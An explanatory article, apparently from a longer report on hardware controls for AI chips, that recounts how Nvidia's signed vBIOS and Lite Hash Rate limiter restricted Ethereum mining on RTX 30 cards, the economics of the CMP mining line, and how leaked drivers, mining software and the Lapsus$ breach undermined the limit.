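Tegra chips are not data-center GPUs, and an attack on one doesn't automatically work on the other. But the Tegra flaw shows the risk of putting all trust in a small piece of permanent code. If a million AI chips had such a flaw, a government relying on controls built into them might have to replace the chips or accept that the controls no longer worked.

In August 2023, two hobbyists released separate tools that, according to TechPowerUp, got around Nvidia's restrictions on installing a vBIOS. Owners could reportedly install a vBIOS they had edited on cards up to the Turing generation. They could also install an unmodified vBIOS from a different model, perhaps one with a higher power limit, on cards as new as the RTX 4090.

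The report about edited firmware may have been too optimistic, because some users who tried it found that the GPU still rejected the altered file. The tools were modified copies of Nvidia's installation program, so they could remove that program's checks but not necessarily those inside the GPU.

The method for newer cards used a vBIOS that Nvidia had signed for another model, so it didn't require breaking a signature. Nvidia seems to have relied partly on software on the owner's computer to check that the vBIOS matched the card. The owner needed administrator access and had to be willing to lose the warranty. A stricter installation program would not help with cards already sold, because their owners could keep using the modified one. Nvidia would have to make the GPU itself do the check.

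Someone who stole Nvidia's private firmware signing keys would not need to exploit any of these flaws. The 2022 theft of internal company data made that kind of theft more plausible.

According to the white paper, Nvidia's current protections are meant to stop software attacks, attempts to restore old firmware and "basic" physical attacks, such as attaching a device to the connection between the processor and the GPU. They are not meant to stop sophisticated physical attacks, an exclusion that CNAS noted is typical of commercial technology of this kind.

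### Protection for the owner, or from the owner

Nvidia presents signed firmware as a safeguard for its customers. Without it, malware could hide in a GPU and survive a full reinstall of the operating system, or one cloud customer could leave malware on the GPU for the next. Nertney and Mandakolathur also want buyers to be able to tell whether someone tampered with the hardware during shipping. These risks are real, especially for companies that rent the same GPU to many different customers.

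But the customer who gets this protection often doesn't own the chip. One stated aim of confidential computing is to keep a system's owners and operators away from the user's data. In the hospital example, the hospital wants to keep its data from the cloud company, which owns the GPU.

Free software developers see the same design as a loss of control. They can read and change Nvidia's kernel modules, but not the firmware that now handles most of the driver's work. For years, Nouveau could not run a card at its normal speed because Nvidia had not signed the code it needed. These developers can accept that signatures keep out malware and still object, since an owner might reasonably want both that protection and the ability to install other firmware.

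A computer can check signatures and still let its owner choose what it runs. Many PCs check signatures when they start, but they accept certificates from several companies, and owners can usually add their own or turn the check off. A GPU could similarly run its owner's firmware and report this accurately in its attestation. A hospital could then refuse to use a GPU running such firmware, while a hobbyist could still use one at home.

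Such a design would preserve much of the protection for customers' data, but Nvidia could no longer enforce power limits or feature restrictions, because owners could replace the firmware that contained them. The exclusive right to sign firmware matters most for limits that owners want to remove, and a government's limit on AI chips would usually be one of those.

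## How the Lite Hash Rate limiter worked and what it was for

In February 2021 Nvidia began selling a gaming card that ran games at full speed but mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum at about half speed. Nvidia later named this limit Lite Hash Rate (LHR). The limiter relied partly on the signed firmware inside the GPU, but it also had to recognize what the card was calculating, which no signature check can do.

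### The shortage of early 2021

Ethereum paid miners for winning a guessing race. A graphics card's hash rate is the number of guesses it makes per second, usually given in millions (MH/s). *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (Xing, 2025) reports that each guess required 64 reads from scattered places in a data set of about 4 gigabytes. A card therefore spent most of its time waiting for memory, which is very fast on gaming cards.

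Cryptocurrency prices had reached record highs, and miners could earn about $15 a day from an RTX 3090, Nvidia's top gaming card, according to *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (Smith and Cutress, 2021), an article on the hardware site AnandTech. Professional miners bought cards by the pallet, sometimes directly from distributors. Gamers found few cards in shops, and those cost far more than usual.

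Nvidia announced two measures on February 18 in a blog post, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021). The drivers for the GeForce RTX 3060, due a week later, would detect Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by around 50 percent. Nvidia would also sell a separate line of cards, called Cryptocurrency Mining Processors (CMP), to professional miners.

Nvidia did not limit cards it had already sold, as it told PC Gamer (*Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'*). It could hardly have limited them, because their owners already had drivers that mined at full speed and, as Smith and Cutress pointed out, could keep using them.

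### How the limiter recognized mining

Nvidia disclosed little about the mechanism. It said the driver reduced the hash rate when it detected "specific attributes" of Ethereum's mining algorithm. It also confirmed that the Linux driver would have the same restriction as the Windows one, which mattered because most dedicated miners probably used Linux.

A limit in the driver alone would have been about as easy to bypass as Code 43. Smith and Cutress warned that miners would need to hack only one driver to remove the limit from every RTX 3060. Nvidia first told PC Gamer that "the software cannot be hacked to remove the limiter". It then gave the magazine a narrower statement, printed in *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*, that end users could not remove the limiter from the driver because of a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the vBIOS. Bryan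 Del Rizzo, an Nvidia spokesman, gave the same explanation on Twitter.

The handshake presumably kept one component from working with an altered version of another. Since owners could not edit a signed vBIOS, Tom's Hardware thought a leaked vBIOS without the limit was a more likely threat than a homemade one. Even with a leaked vBIOS, somebody would have had to rewrite the driver to match.

In March 2021 Nvidia mistakenly released a development driver that lifted the limit in some setups. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, concluded from this and from miners' experiments that the limiter also looked for indirect signs of mining by checking whether the card had a monitor attached and whether it was using a narrow "x1" connection to the computer. Miners often use x1 connections to attach many cards to one computer, but hardly any gamers do.

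In *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070, & 3060 Ti*, Smith wrote that Ethereum mining was easy to tell apart from games, and even from other computing work, because it was limited by memory bandwidth and made up almost entirely of random reads. He had not seen the limiter slow down any other program on the RTX 3060. This is encouraging evidence that false alarms were rare, but it comes from one reviewer's use of the card, and Nvidia did not give a false-alarm rate.

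Several basic facts about the limiter remain unknown. Nvidia never explained which attributes the driver measured, or whether firmware on the GPU did part of the detection. Smith and Cutress could not tell whether the card would slow down by lowering its clock speed or by using only half its hardware. A commercial limiter can work well enough without outsiders knowing these details, but a government that relied on one, or a foreign state that had agreed to accept it, would probably insist on knowing them.

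### The revised limiter and the LHR label

Nvidia revised the limiter within three months. RTX 3060 cards shipped from mid-May 2021 required driver 466.27 or a newer one, so they could not use the faulty driver from March. Smith thought that the new version most likely worked as a chain:

1. Nvidia burned one or two fuses in each new chip so that it would reject any older vBIOS.
2. The newer vBIOS refused to work with an older driver.
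3. The newer driver detected mining and helped to enforce the limit.

The minimum driver version is established, but Smith's account of the fuses is an educated guess. Nvidia told him it would not label the revised cards differently, so a buyer could not tell from the box which version was inside.

On May 18 Nvidia extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. It had launched these models in late 2020 with no limit, so it now had its partners put "Lite Hash Rate" or "LHR" on the boxes and in shop listings, according to Wuebbling's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. Smith suspected that the labels were also legally necessary, because Nvidia was adding a restriction to products already on sale. HEXUS, a hardware news site, noted that in this announcement Nvidia did not explain the technology or mention that it had changed.

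Unlike with the RTX 3060, Nvidia had already signed and distributed vBIOS versions for these three models that lacked the limiter, and an owner might have tried to install one on a new card. Wccftech reported that the new cards would use GPUs with new model numbers. This is consistent with the new chips rejecting the old vBIOS, but doesn't prove that they did. The new cards also needed driver 466.71 or later. Their specifications and suggested prices otherwise stayed the same.

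Nvidia quickly extended the limiter across its range. More than 80 percent of the Ampere GeForce cards it shipped between May and July 2021 had the limiter, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2022 Results*. By January 2022 nearly all of its desktop Ampere cards did. Nvidia recalled no cards, and the unrestricted ones that miners had already bought kept their full hash rate.

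### What the limiter cost a miner

Nvidia's suggested price for the RTX 3060 was $329. Suppose the card could mine at 50 MH/s without the limiter and 25 MH/s with it. (The faster RTX 3060 Ti reached about 60 MH/s.) If each MH/s earns $0.08 a day, the unrestricted card earns $4 a day and pays for itself in about 82 days, ignoring electricity costs. The limited card earns $2 a day and takes about 165 days.

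Daily income per MH/s changed a great deal during 2021. In February it was about $0.12, based on Smith and Cutress's figure of $15 a day for an RTX 3090, which mined at 121 MH/s. The later figures in the table come from The Cryptonomist, a cryptocurrency news site.

| Date | Daily income per MH/s | Payback at 50 MH/s | Payback at 25 MH/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | $0.12 | 53 days | 106 days |
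| Mid-May 2021 (peak) | $0.28 | 24 days | 47 days |
| June–July 2021 (low) | $0.05 | 132 days | 263 days |
| November 2021 | $0.09 | 73 days | 146 days |

The limiter doubled the payback time at any given income, but changes in the market had a larger effect. At the mid-May income rate, a miner with a limited card would have recovered its price in 47 days, sooner than a miner with an unrestricted card at the February rate. The May rate did not last, and miners could not have relied on it.

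Electricity makes the limiter more effective when mining income is low. If the card draws 120 watts and power costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running it costs about $0.29 a day. At the summer low of $0.05, payback then takes 149 days without the limiter and 342 days with it. (The limited card might draw less power, which would narrow the gap.)

Mining on the RTX 3060 therefore remained possible, and even profitable in a good month. Wuebbling claimed only that the limit would make the cards "less desirable to miners". That could be enough to protect sales to gamers, since miners had other cards they could buy, including the ones Nvidia was now making for them.

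### The cards Nvidia made for miners

The first four CMP cards were unimpressive next to the gaming cards they were meant to replace. The 90HX mined more slowly than an RTX 3080 and used about 40 percent more power. Smith and Cutress thought it would make financial sense only at around $600. Miners paid more than twice that, according to Xing's estimates of market prices.

| Card | Hash rate | Power | Average price in 2021 | Price per MH/s (midpoint) |
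|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMP 30HX | 26 MH/s | 125 W | $700–800 | $29 |
| CMP 40HX | 36 MH/s | 185 W | $600–700 | $18 |
| CMP 50HX | 45 MH/s | 250 W | $700–900 | $18 |
| CMP 90HX | 86 MH/s | 320 W | $1,400–1,700 | $18 |
| CMP 170HX | 164 MH/s | 250 W | $4,000–5,000 | $27 |

At its suggested price, even a limited RTX 3060 cost $13 per MH/s, less than any of these. But few people could find one at that price. Above about $450, the limited card cost a miner more per MH/s than the cheaper CMP cards did. Without the limiter, it would have remained the better buy up to about $900. The limiter made the CMP line easier to sell by making GeForce cards worth less to miners.

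Nvidia also limited the CMP cards, which had no display outputs, so owners could not resell them to gamers in the usual way. Wuebbling presented this as an advantage, saying it improved airflow and let miners pack the cards more closely. The cards also ran at a lower peak voltage and clock speed, which he said made mining more efficient.

The CMP 170HX had different restrictions. It shares its core architecture with the A100, then Nvidia's leading data-center chip, but has a slow connection to the rest of the computer. Nvidia also slowed its ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which Xing found could run more than 15 times faster. These restrictions did little harm to mining. Each guess needs 64 reads of 128 bytes, or 8,192 bytes, so the card's memory, at 1,493 gigabytes a second, allows at most about 182 million guesses a second. The card manages 164 million, 90 percent of that ceiling. Nvidia could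 therefore slow most of what an AI developer would want from the chip with little effect on mining, which presumably kept A100 customers from buying a $4,500 mining card instead.

The CMP business was short-lived. Nvidia reported CMP revenue separately in each quarter of its fiscal year 2022. The first figure comes from the *NVDA Q1 2022 Earnings Call*, and the last two come from the *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results*.

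| Quarter ending | CMP revenue | Gaming revenue |
|---|---|---|
| May 2, 2021 | $155 million | $2,760 million |
| August 1, 2021 | $266 million | $3,061 million |
| October 31, 2021 | $105 million | $3,221 million |
| January 30, 2022 | $24 million | $3,420 million |

CMP revenue for the year totaled $550 million, about 2 percent of Nvidia's $26.9 billion in revenue. Xing estimates that this represented very roughly half a million cards. By the following fiscal year, CMP revenue was "nominal", according to the market research firm Jon Peddie Research.

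Nvidia had expected to sell $400 million of CMP cards in the second quarter. In its earnings call, transcribed in *輝達 (NVDA) 2022 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, it attributed the shortfall to reduced mining profitability. The drop in daily mining income from $0.28 to $0.05 per MH/s supports that explanation for the summer. Reduced profitability explains the winter less well, because income had recovered to almost $0.09 by November and CMP sales still fell to $24 million. Miners may have come to prefer cards they could resell, particularly as they found ways around the limiter on GeForce cards.

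### Helping gamers, and other motives

Nvidia said it wanted to get more GeForce cards to gamers at better prices, and it had good commercial reasons to mean this. Gaming was its largest business, and Smith and Cutress thought months of empty shelves could damage the brand and drive away customers Nvidia would need after the boom.

The limiter also cost Nvidia little. During the shortage, Nvidia could sell every card it made, so if a miner decided against an RTX 3060, somebody else would buy it. In 2017, when miners were adding to GeForce sales, Nvidia had exempted them from the data-center clause. By 2021, their extra demand was worth much less to Nvidia, at least while supply was short.

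Separating miners from gamers also let Nvidia price mining cards by what miners would pay, without raising the price of gaming cards, and decide how many cards went to each group. Smith and Cutress wrote that Nvidia had built its business on rigid market segmentation, and they expected the CMP line to have a more lasting effect than the limiter.

Nvidia also had to compete with used cards. After the previous mining boom collapsed in 2018, miners sold their GeForce cards second-hand, and one AnandTech reader recalled buying a pair of cheap GTX 1070s that December. CMP cards could not return to the gaming market in this way, and every GeForce card that the limiter kept from a miner was one fewer to be resold later. Nvidia's interest here conflicted with that of gamers, who benefit from cheap used cards after a boom.

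Critics also doubted Nvidia's claim that the CMP line did not reduce the supply of gaming cards. Nvidia said the chips in CMP cards did not meet GeForce specifications. That is plausible for chips with a defective display circuit, which would otherwise go to waste. Tom's Hardware, in *Nvidia's Gaming, Datacenter GPU Sales Set Records as Mining Craze Continues*, added that CMP chips were easier to produce because Nvidia did not have to test their graphics functions. But another AnandTech reader argued that Nvidia would make 60 gaming cards and 40 mining cards instead of 100 gaming cards. Someone else replied that at least two CMP models used the older Turing design. Even those models needed memory chips and factory time, so the CMP line probably had a small effect on gamers.

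The best evidence of what Nvidia's managers wanted concerns the earlier boom. In May 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, settled a case against the company over its reports to investors in 2017. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2022), Nvidia's senior managers had said privately that they wanted to capture the demand from miners and shelter the gaming business from them. Nvidia responded with its first line of mining cards, also known as CMP. Those cards were the direct predecessors of the 2021 products, and management's two goals match the two announcements of February 18, 2021 very closely.

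The SEC charged Nvidia with inadequate disclosure about mining's effect on its gaming sales. Nvidia's gaming revenue grew by 52 percent in the second quarter of its fiscal year 2018 and by 25 percent in the third, compared with a year earlier. The company could not track which gaming cards went to miners, but its sales staff, especially in China, reported that mining was driving much of the demand, and internal estimates also showed a significant effect. Nvidia told investors that mining had raised sales in the part of the business that included CMP cards, but not that it had raised gaming sales. The SEC found that this omission gave a misleading impression of how dependable the growth was. Nvidia paid a $5.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

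The SEC case shows another advantage of keeping miners out of the gaming business. Revenue from CMP cards is easy to count and report, whereas Nvidia still told investors in early 2022 that it had "limited visibility" into how much mining affected demand for its GPUs. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, nevertheless accused Nvidia of obscuring its results by including CMP sales in a category called "OEM and Other", although Nvidia did publish the CMP number each quarter. The SEC's order does not concern the limiter, and it does not show that Nvidia built LHR to satisfy the SEC.

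Nvidia's choice of targets also suggests that it was protecting particular sales. It exempted the $1,500 RTX 3090, which Smith explained gave miners a poorer return than the cheaper models did. At the suggested price, the card cost about $12 per MH/s with no limiter, almost the same as a limited RTX 3060, so its price already did much to deter miners. Nvidia also limited only Ethereum mining, so miners could still switch to other coins if they found them profitable enough. Nvidia probably did want to help gamers, but it did so in the way that best suited its own sales.

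### A limit on a kind of computation

Of Nvidia's limits, LHR is the closest precedent for a rule about what people may compute. The data-center clause depends on where a card is, vGPU licensing on whether a virtual machine has a license, and the encoding cap on the number of simultaneous encoding sessions. With LHR, the owner could run any program, and the card slowed down only when it detected one particular calculation.

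Most other commercial controls on hardware don't classify the calculations that software performs. Some check the software's identity or integrity instead. In a December 2024 article, CNAS gives the examples of iPhones, which block unauthorized apps, and of Google's remote checks that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. The offline licensing that O'Gara and colleagues discuss would likewise let a government decide who may run AI chips but not, by itself, which calculations the chips perform.

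Readers commenting on AnandTech's article about Nvidia's announcement argued over whether a chipmaker could reliably tell one kind of calculation from another. Billy Tallis wrote that a chipmaker can easily measure whether someone is running a processor too fast, but that working out what a piece of software is for is an entirely different problem. He compared Nvidia's plan to putting an antivirus program in the driver, and expected it to end badly. Another reader, Butterfish, replied that miners are much less adaptable than virus writers. Butterfish argued that Ethereum's users could change its algorithm only by splitting the currency in two, while Nvidia could update the vBIOS with every new batch of cards.

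Butterfish's point largely explains why detection was feasible. A miner could change the timing or order of the work to disguise it, but each guess still needed the same 64 reads, or the network would reject the result. People who train AI models, by contrast, can change the size of the model, the precision of the numbers or the way they divide the work among chips, and still get a usable model.

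## How the mining limiter was bypassed and then removed

Ethereum's rigid algorithm made mining fairly easy to recognize, but the limiter on the first RTX 3060 cards lasted only 18 days. The card went on sale on February 25, 2021, and on March 15 the Japanese site PC Watch reported that owners could get around the limit. Similar reports a week earlier had been wrong. According to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked via beta driver*, the screenshots in those reports showed a different cryptocurrency.

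### A driver that Nvidia released by mistake

The week before, Nvidia had given a development driver, version 470.05, to programmers and members of Microsoft's Windows Insider testing program. The German sites HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase found that the driver removed the limit. HardwareLuxx's card went from 21.7 MH/s to over 41 MH/s, according to bit-tech's *GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate unleashed by development driver* (2021). Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining* reports a similar result on another manufacturer's card, which reached 50 MH/s with its memory running faster than standard. At that rate, a card bought for $329 would have paid for itself in about 62 days.

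Accounts of PC Watch's method differ. bit-tech understood that it required a modified driver and BIOS, but neither needed modifying according to XDA Developers' translation. The disagreement matters little, because the card HardwareLuxx tested mined faster with its original vBIOS. It reached only about 35 MH/s with a changed vBIOS and passed 41 MH/s after the testers restored the original, according to their account, quoted in Mui's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 Cryptomining Limiter Can Be Bypassed*.

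The driver removed the limit only if the RTX 3060 was the computer's primary card and had a display connected, according to Notebookcheck's *NVIDIA attempts to close the stable door after the horse has bolted*. Otherwise the limiter cut in after a few minutes. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, adds that the check for a narrow connection still worked, and that the driver was for Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux. A gamer who mined overnight therefore gained far more than a large mining farm. However, TechPowerUp reported that a user of the Quasar Zone forum had fooled the display check.

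Nvidia admitted that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* reports that a simple search still turned up working copies on other sites. The driver had no expiry date, so owners of the first cards could keep using it indefinitely. bit-tech raised the possibility that Nvidia had deliberately lifted the limit on single cards while keeping it on mining rigs. That seems unlikely, because Nvidia soon revised the card to block the driver and was about to sell CMP cards to miners.

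Smith's explanation is that the card checked for Nvidia's signature, which driver 470.05 had. This is more convincing than Notebookcheck's view that the driver had somehow broken the "secure handshake" that Nvidia said protected the limiter. The handshake could reject an altered driver, but evidently not a genuine one that lacked part of the limiter. Nvidia had also said that owners would not be able to restore full speed by going back to an older driver. That was true in February, when every driver for the RTX 3060 contained the limiter, but after March owners of the first cards could go back to 470.05.

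### Revised cards and partial workarounds

Nvidia could fix the mistake only in cards it had not yet made. The revised RTX 3060 of May 2021 needed driver 466.27 or newer and used the GA106-302 chip, which had a new hardware ID, according to Igor's Lab's *Is the Empire striking back?*. Driver 470.05 did not recognize that ID, so it did not work with the new card. Nvidia may have used the new ID alongside the fuses that Smith suspected, or instead of them.

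The revision worked. TechPowerUp reported that the site Expreview measured about 21 MH/s on one of the new cards from the moment mining began. Cards with the first version had started at about 40 MH/s and slowed only after a while. Smith also thought the limiter on the original cards had largely held up, because it used several separate checks and the March driver had disabled only some of them.

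Miners then found a different kind of weakness. On August 15, 2021, a new version of the mining program NBMiner raised the speed of limited cards from 50 percent of their full rate to 68–70 percent, according to TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021). Users only had to run the new version, which worked on the limited RTX 3080, 3070, 3060 Ti and 3060. The program's change log, which a user copied into Hiveon's *NBMiner update unlocks up to 70% of NVIDIA RTX 30 LHR series*, lists support for Windows and Linux.

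Since NBMiner's users kept Nvidia's driver, the weakness was presumably in how the limiter detected or slowed mining rather than in the signatures. Each guess still needed its 64 memory reads, but the program may have changed their timing or pattern enough to avoid the full penalty. The extra speed would have cut the payback time of an RTX 3060 from 146 days to about 104, at the suggested price of $329 and the mining income of November 2021, compared with 73 days for a card without the limiter.

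Another program, T-Rex, took advantage of the limiter's narrow target. It mined Ethereum at about 70 percent of full speed and used the remaining 30 percent of the card to mine a second coin, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*.

Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told a UBS investor conference that miners would not be able to unlock the cards completely because the cards worked only with Nvidia's own drivers, according to ForkLog's *Nvidia rules out full unlock of LHR GPUs for Ethereum mining*. Her argument did not address NBMiner's method, which had already recovered part of the speed without replacing the driver. Nvidia later put a third version of the limiter in two models, the RTX 3050 and a 12-gigabyte RTX 3080, but the earlier cards kept the version that miners had partly defeated.

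### What Lapsus$ stole and what it claimed

In February 2022 the criminal group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's systems. According to SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Hacked*, the group first asked for money and later added other demands. In one message, reproduced by Sophos, it threatened to publish a folder of hardware files unless Nvidia released an update removing the limiter from every RTX 30 card. On March 1 the group also demanded that Nvidia make its drivers open source.

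Lapsus$ proved some of the theft by publishing stolen data. It released about 20 gigabytes, including source code and a database of employee credentials, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Employee Data Leaked, Hackers Threaten Trade Secrets*. The credentials belonged to more than 71,000 employees, and the leaked code included DLSS, Nvidia's software for raising frame rates in games, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia hackers leak employee credentials*. The leak also contained code-signing certificates, which criminals used to make malware look like genuine Nvidia software to Windows, according to Windows Central's *Leaked NVIDIA data is being used to bypass Windows security*.

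The group claimed to have taken much more, a terabyte, during a week with administrator access. Venafi, a security company, repeated that figure as fact, while Sophos called it a claim. Lapsus$ also said that its hardware folder contained "everything about falcon". PC Gamer did not know what that meant (*Hacker group threatens to release bypass of Nvidia's hash rate limiter*), but it presumably referred to the Falcon processors inside Nvidia's GPUs. Detailed documents about them could have helped an attacker look for flaws. The group also said it was selling a way around the second version of the limiter. PC Gamer could not confirm this. According to Wickens's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*, the group apparently never published a bypass before its suspected members were arrested.

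The stolen certificates were for Windows software. None of these reports shows that Lapsus$ obtained the private keys Nvidia uses to sign GPU firmware. Anyone with those keys could have signed a vBIOS without the limiter, but no such vBIOS seems to have appeared in the following weeks.

Nvidia did not give in. The demand shows that the limiter still mattered to some miners a year after Nvidia introduced it, or at least that the thieves thought so.

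### The full unlock of May 2022

On May 7, 2022, the Slovenian mining company NiceHash announced that a test version of its QuickMiner program removed the limit completely (絵踏, 2022). The program worked only on Windows and only for Ethereum. NiceHash did not explain its method, presumably to make it harder for Nvidia to respond (Mann, 2022, *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock*). By NiceHash's figures, an RTX 3060 would now reach about 50 MH/s, a 10-gigabyte RTX 3080 about 98 and an RTX 3080 Ti about 120.

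Tom's Hardware tested the program on an RTX 3080 Ti, whose mining speed rose from 77 MH/s to between 108 and 110 MH/s, at a lower memory speed than NiceHash had assumed. The initial 77 MH/s was already about 70 percent of the final speed, so it may have been measured with a program that partly bypassed the limiter. The 12-gigabyte RTX 3080, which had the third version of the limiter, stayed at around 65 MH/s.

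The third version did not last much longer. On May 19, NiceHash restored 90 percent of the mining speed of both remaining models, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022). A reader commenting on Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* wrote that NBMiner had offered the same unlock more than a week earlier.

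NBMiner had also produced a full unlock for the older versions, on Linux, at almost the same time as NiceHash. TweakTown's *NVIDIA LHR crypto mining gimp has been unlocked, for Linux at least* found the timing suspicious and speculated that the two teams were in contact, or even that Nvidia had helped them. The stolen data might also explain the timing, since both unlocks came about ten weeks after the theft. No public evidence supports any of these theories, and both teams had been working on the problem for months.

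In February 2022, about a week before Lapsus$ offered its own bypass for sale, a supposed unlocking tool turned out to contain malware, according to TechSpot. Having to trust software from strangers may have deterred a few miners from trying to unlock their cards' full speed.

### After Ethereum ended mining

In the Merge on September 15, 2022, Ethereum switched to a system that does not need mining. On October 13, TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported that the limiter was gone from driver 522.25. With that driver, a Reddit user's RTX 3080 Ti reached 112 MH/s, twice its usual rate. KitGuru's *Nvidia removes Lite Hash Rate limiter with its latest graphics driver* reported that the Linux driver 520.56.06 lacked the limiter too.

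Nvidia did not mention the change in its release notes and does not seem to have announced it elsewhere. Users discovered it by running mining software. By contrast, Nvidia had introduced the limiter in February 2021 with a blog post and press briefings.

TechPowerUp called the removal a last attempt to clear unsold RTX 30 cards. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) found this implausible because few miners were left to buy them. In its test, removing the limiter raised an RTX 3080 Ti's speed from 75 MH/s to over 103 when mining Ethereum Classic, a much smaller coin with nearly the same algorithm. But PC Gamer estimated that a card drawing 300 watts would need about 600 MH/s to come close to breaking even. The simplest explanation is that Nvidia no longer wanted to maintain a limiter that had stopped serving a purpose.

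A new driver was enough to restore full mining speed, so the fuses and firmware in these cards could not have been enforcing the limit on their own. They may have forced owners to use an approved driver, but Nvidia could still turn the limit off by changing that driver. Nvidia could have removed the limiter the same way when Lapsus$ demanded it.

### How long the limiter held

The limiter worked fully on the original RTX 3060 from February 25 to March 15, 2021, except against the forum user who got past the display check. After that, owners who met the conditions could mine at full speed. The second version of the limiter, used on the revised RTX 3060 and other cards, worked better.

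| Period | Length | Best Ethereum speed with public software |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May to August 15, 2021 | About 92 days | 50 percent |
| August 15, 2021 to May 7, 2022 | 265 days | About 70 percent |
| May 7 to September 15, 2022 | 131 days | 100 percent |

The limiter therefore worked fully for three months and at least partly for almost a year. A full unlock without the March driver's conditions came a little over 14 months after the first RTX 3060 launched.

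A miner who bought one of the limited cards in mid-May 2021, always used the best software available, and mined until the Merge would have lost half of the card's output for 92 days and 30 percent of it for 265 days. The total loss would equal about 126 days of full-speed mining out of a possible 488, or 26 percent, and more for a miner who was slow to update.

### Whether it changed who bought the cards

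The price of Ethereum makes the limiter's effect hard to measure. Tom's Hardware's *eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023* (2023) found that in June 2021 the prices of graphics cards on eBay correlated very strongly with what the cards could earn by mining.

Card prices fell soon after Nvidia extended the limiter in May 2021, but the limiter was probably not the main reason. According to TechPowerUp, the average eBay price per MH/s dropped from $26 to $20 in the weeks after May 16. The price of the RTX 3090, which never had the limiter, fell by 32 percent, while prices of the RTX 3080 and 3070 fell by 25 percent. If the limiter had driven the decline, the RTX 3090 should have fallen least. According to 3DCenter figures reported by TechPowerUp, prices rose again later that summer, and they rose more for Nvidia's cards than for AMD's, which had no limiter.

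The March driver provides a small natural experiment. In the first half of that month, when the limiter still worked, the RTX 3060 sold for an average of $922 on eBay, according to Tom's Hardware. At that price, a miner would have paid about $37 per MH/s, against $22 for an unrestricted RTX 3060 Ti. At full speed, the RTX 3060 cost less than $19 per MH/s. If miners had rushed to buy it, its price might have approached $1,100. Instead it averaged $931 in late March, while the prices of Nvidia's other cards fell by 2 or 3 percent. Either the conditions on the driver put miners off, or gamers and resellers were already setting the price. The $9 difference means very little, because Tom's Hardware also changed how it collected prices between the two periods.

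Comparing limited and unrestricted versions of the same model is a better test, because they differ in nothing else a buyer would care about. 3DTested's *eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023* (2023), a copy of the same price index, lists the unrestricted versions of the RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti at prices about 10 to 20 percent higher. In mid-September 2021, the RTX 3070, some of which lacked the limiter, sold for $1,213, slightly more than the $1,174 price of the faster RTX 3070 Ti, which always had it.

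An unrestricted card mined about 43 percent faster than a limited card running at 70 percent of its full mining speed, so a miner who could find one at a 20 percent premium would have done well to buy it. Nvidia wanted miners to make that choice because it would leave more of the limited cards for gamers. But new unrestricted cards had become scarce by then, and a miner who couldn't find one might still have bought a limited card.

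In January 2022, PCMag interviewed miners who called the limiter pointless, including one who owned about 95 GPUs, according to The FPS Review's *NVIDIA's Lite Hash Rate Limiter Is Pointless, Cryptocurrency Miners Say*. The miners agreed that the limiter worked as advertised, but they had bought limited cards anyway because of the shortage, according to Notebookcheck. These were a few self-selected miners, and anyone the limiter had discouraged would have been less likely to take part.

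The figures on miners' purchases are too poor to settle the matter. Jon Peddie Research estimated that miners and speculators took 25 percent of the graphics cards shipped in the first quarter of 2021, according to Tom's Hardware's *700,000 GPUs Shipped to Cryptominers in the First Quarter of 2021* (2021). Most cards did not yet have the limiter, so the estimate could serve as a baseline for a later one. But PC Gamer's *Cryptominers grabbed 25% of all GPUs at the start of 2021* cautions that the estimate counts only professional operations and depends on large assumptions about how people buy and use cards. Nvidia had no better numbers. Kress said in May 2021 that mining had helped gaming sales, but that the extent was hard to determine.

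CMP sales fell sharply in the quarter in which NBMiner released its partial workaround, but Tyson, in *Nvidia reports record revenue of $7.10bn but CMP sales divebombed*, could not tell from Nvidia's statements whether miners had stopped buying the cards or Nvidia had made fewer of them. The limiter did no visible damage to Nvidia's main business, gaming, for which the company reported revenue of $12.46 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2022, up 61 percent.

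By the time the limiter was fully unlocked, few people had reason to care. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) reported that card prices had been falling since at least the beginning of 2022. Tom's Hardware estimated in May that an unlocked RTX 3080 Ti would earn about $3.50 a day. A miner who bought one at its $1,200 list price on the day of NiceHash's announcement would have recovered only about $460 by the Merge, even if that rate had lasted.

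### A broken control or a useful delay

The limiter did not work as Nvidia said it would. Nvidia had told the press that users could not remove it, and Kress had ruled out a complete unlock. Within three weeks Nvidia disabled much of it by accident, and ordinary mining programs later bypassed the rest without requiring special equipment or skill from users. Each improvement to the limiter applied only to new cards.

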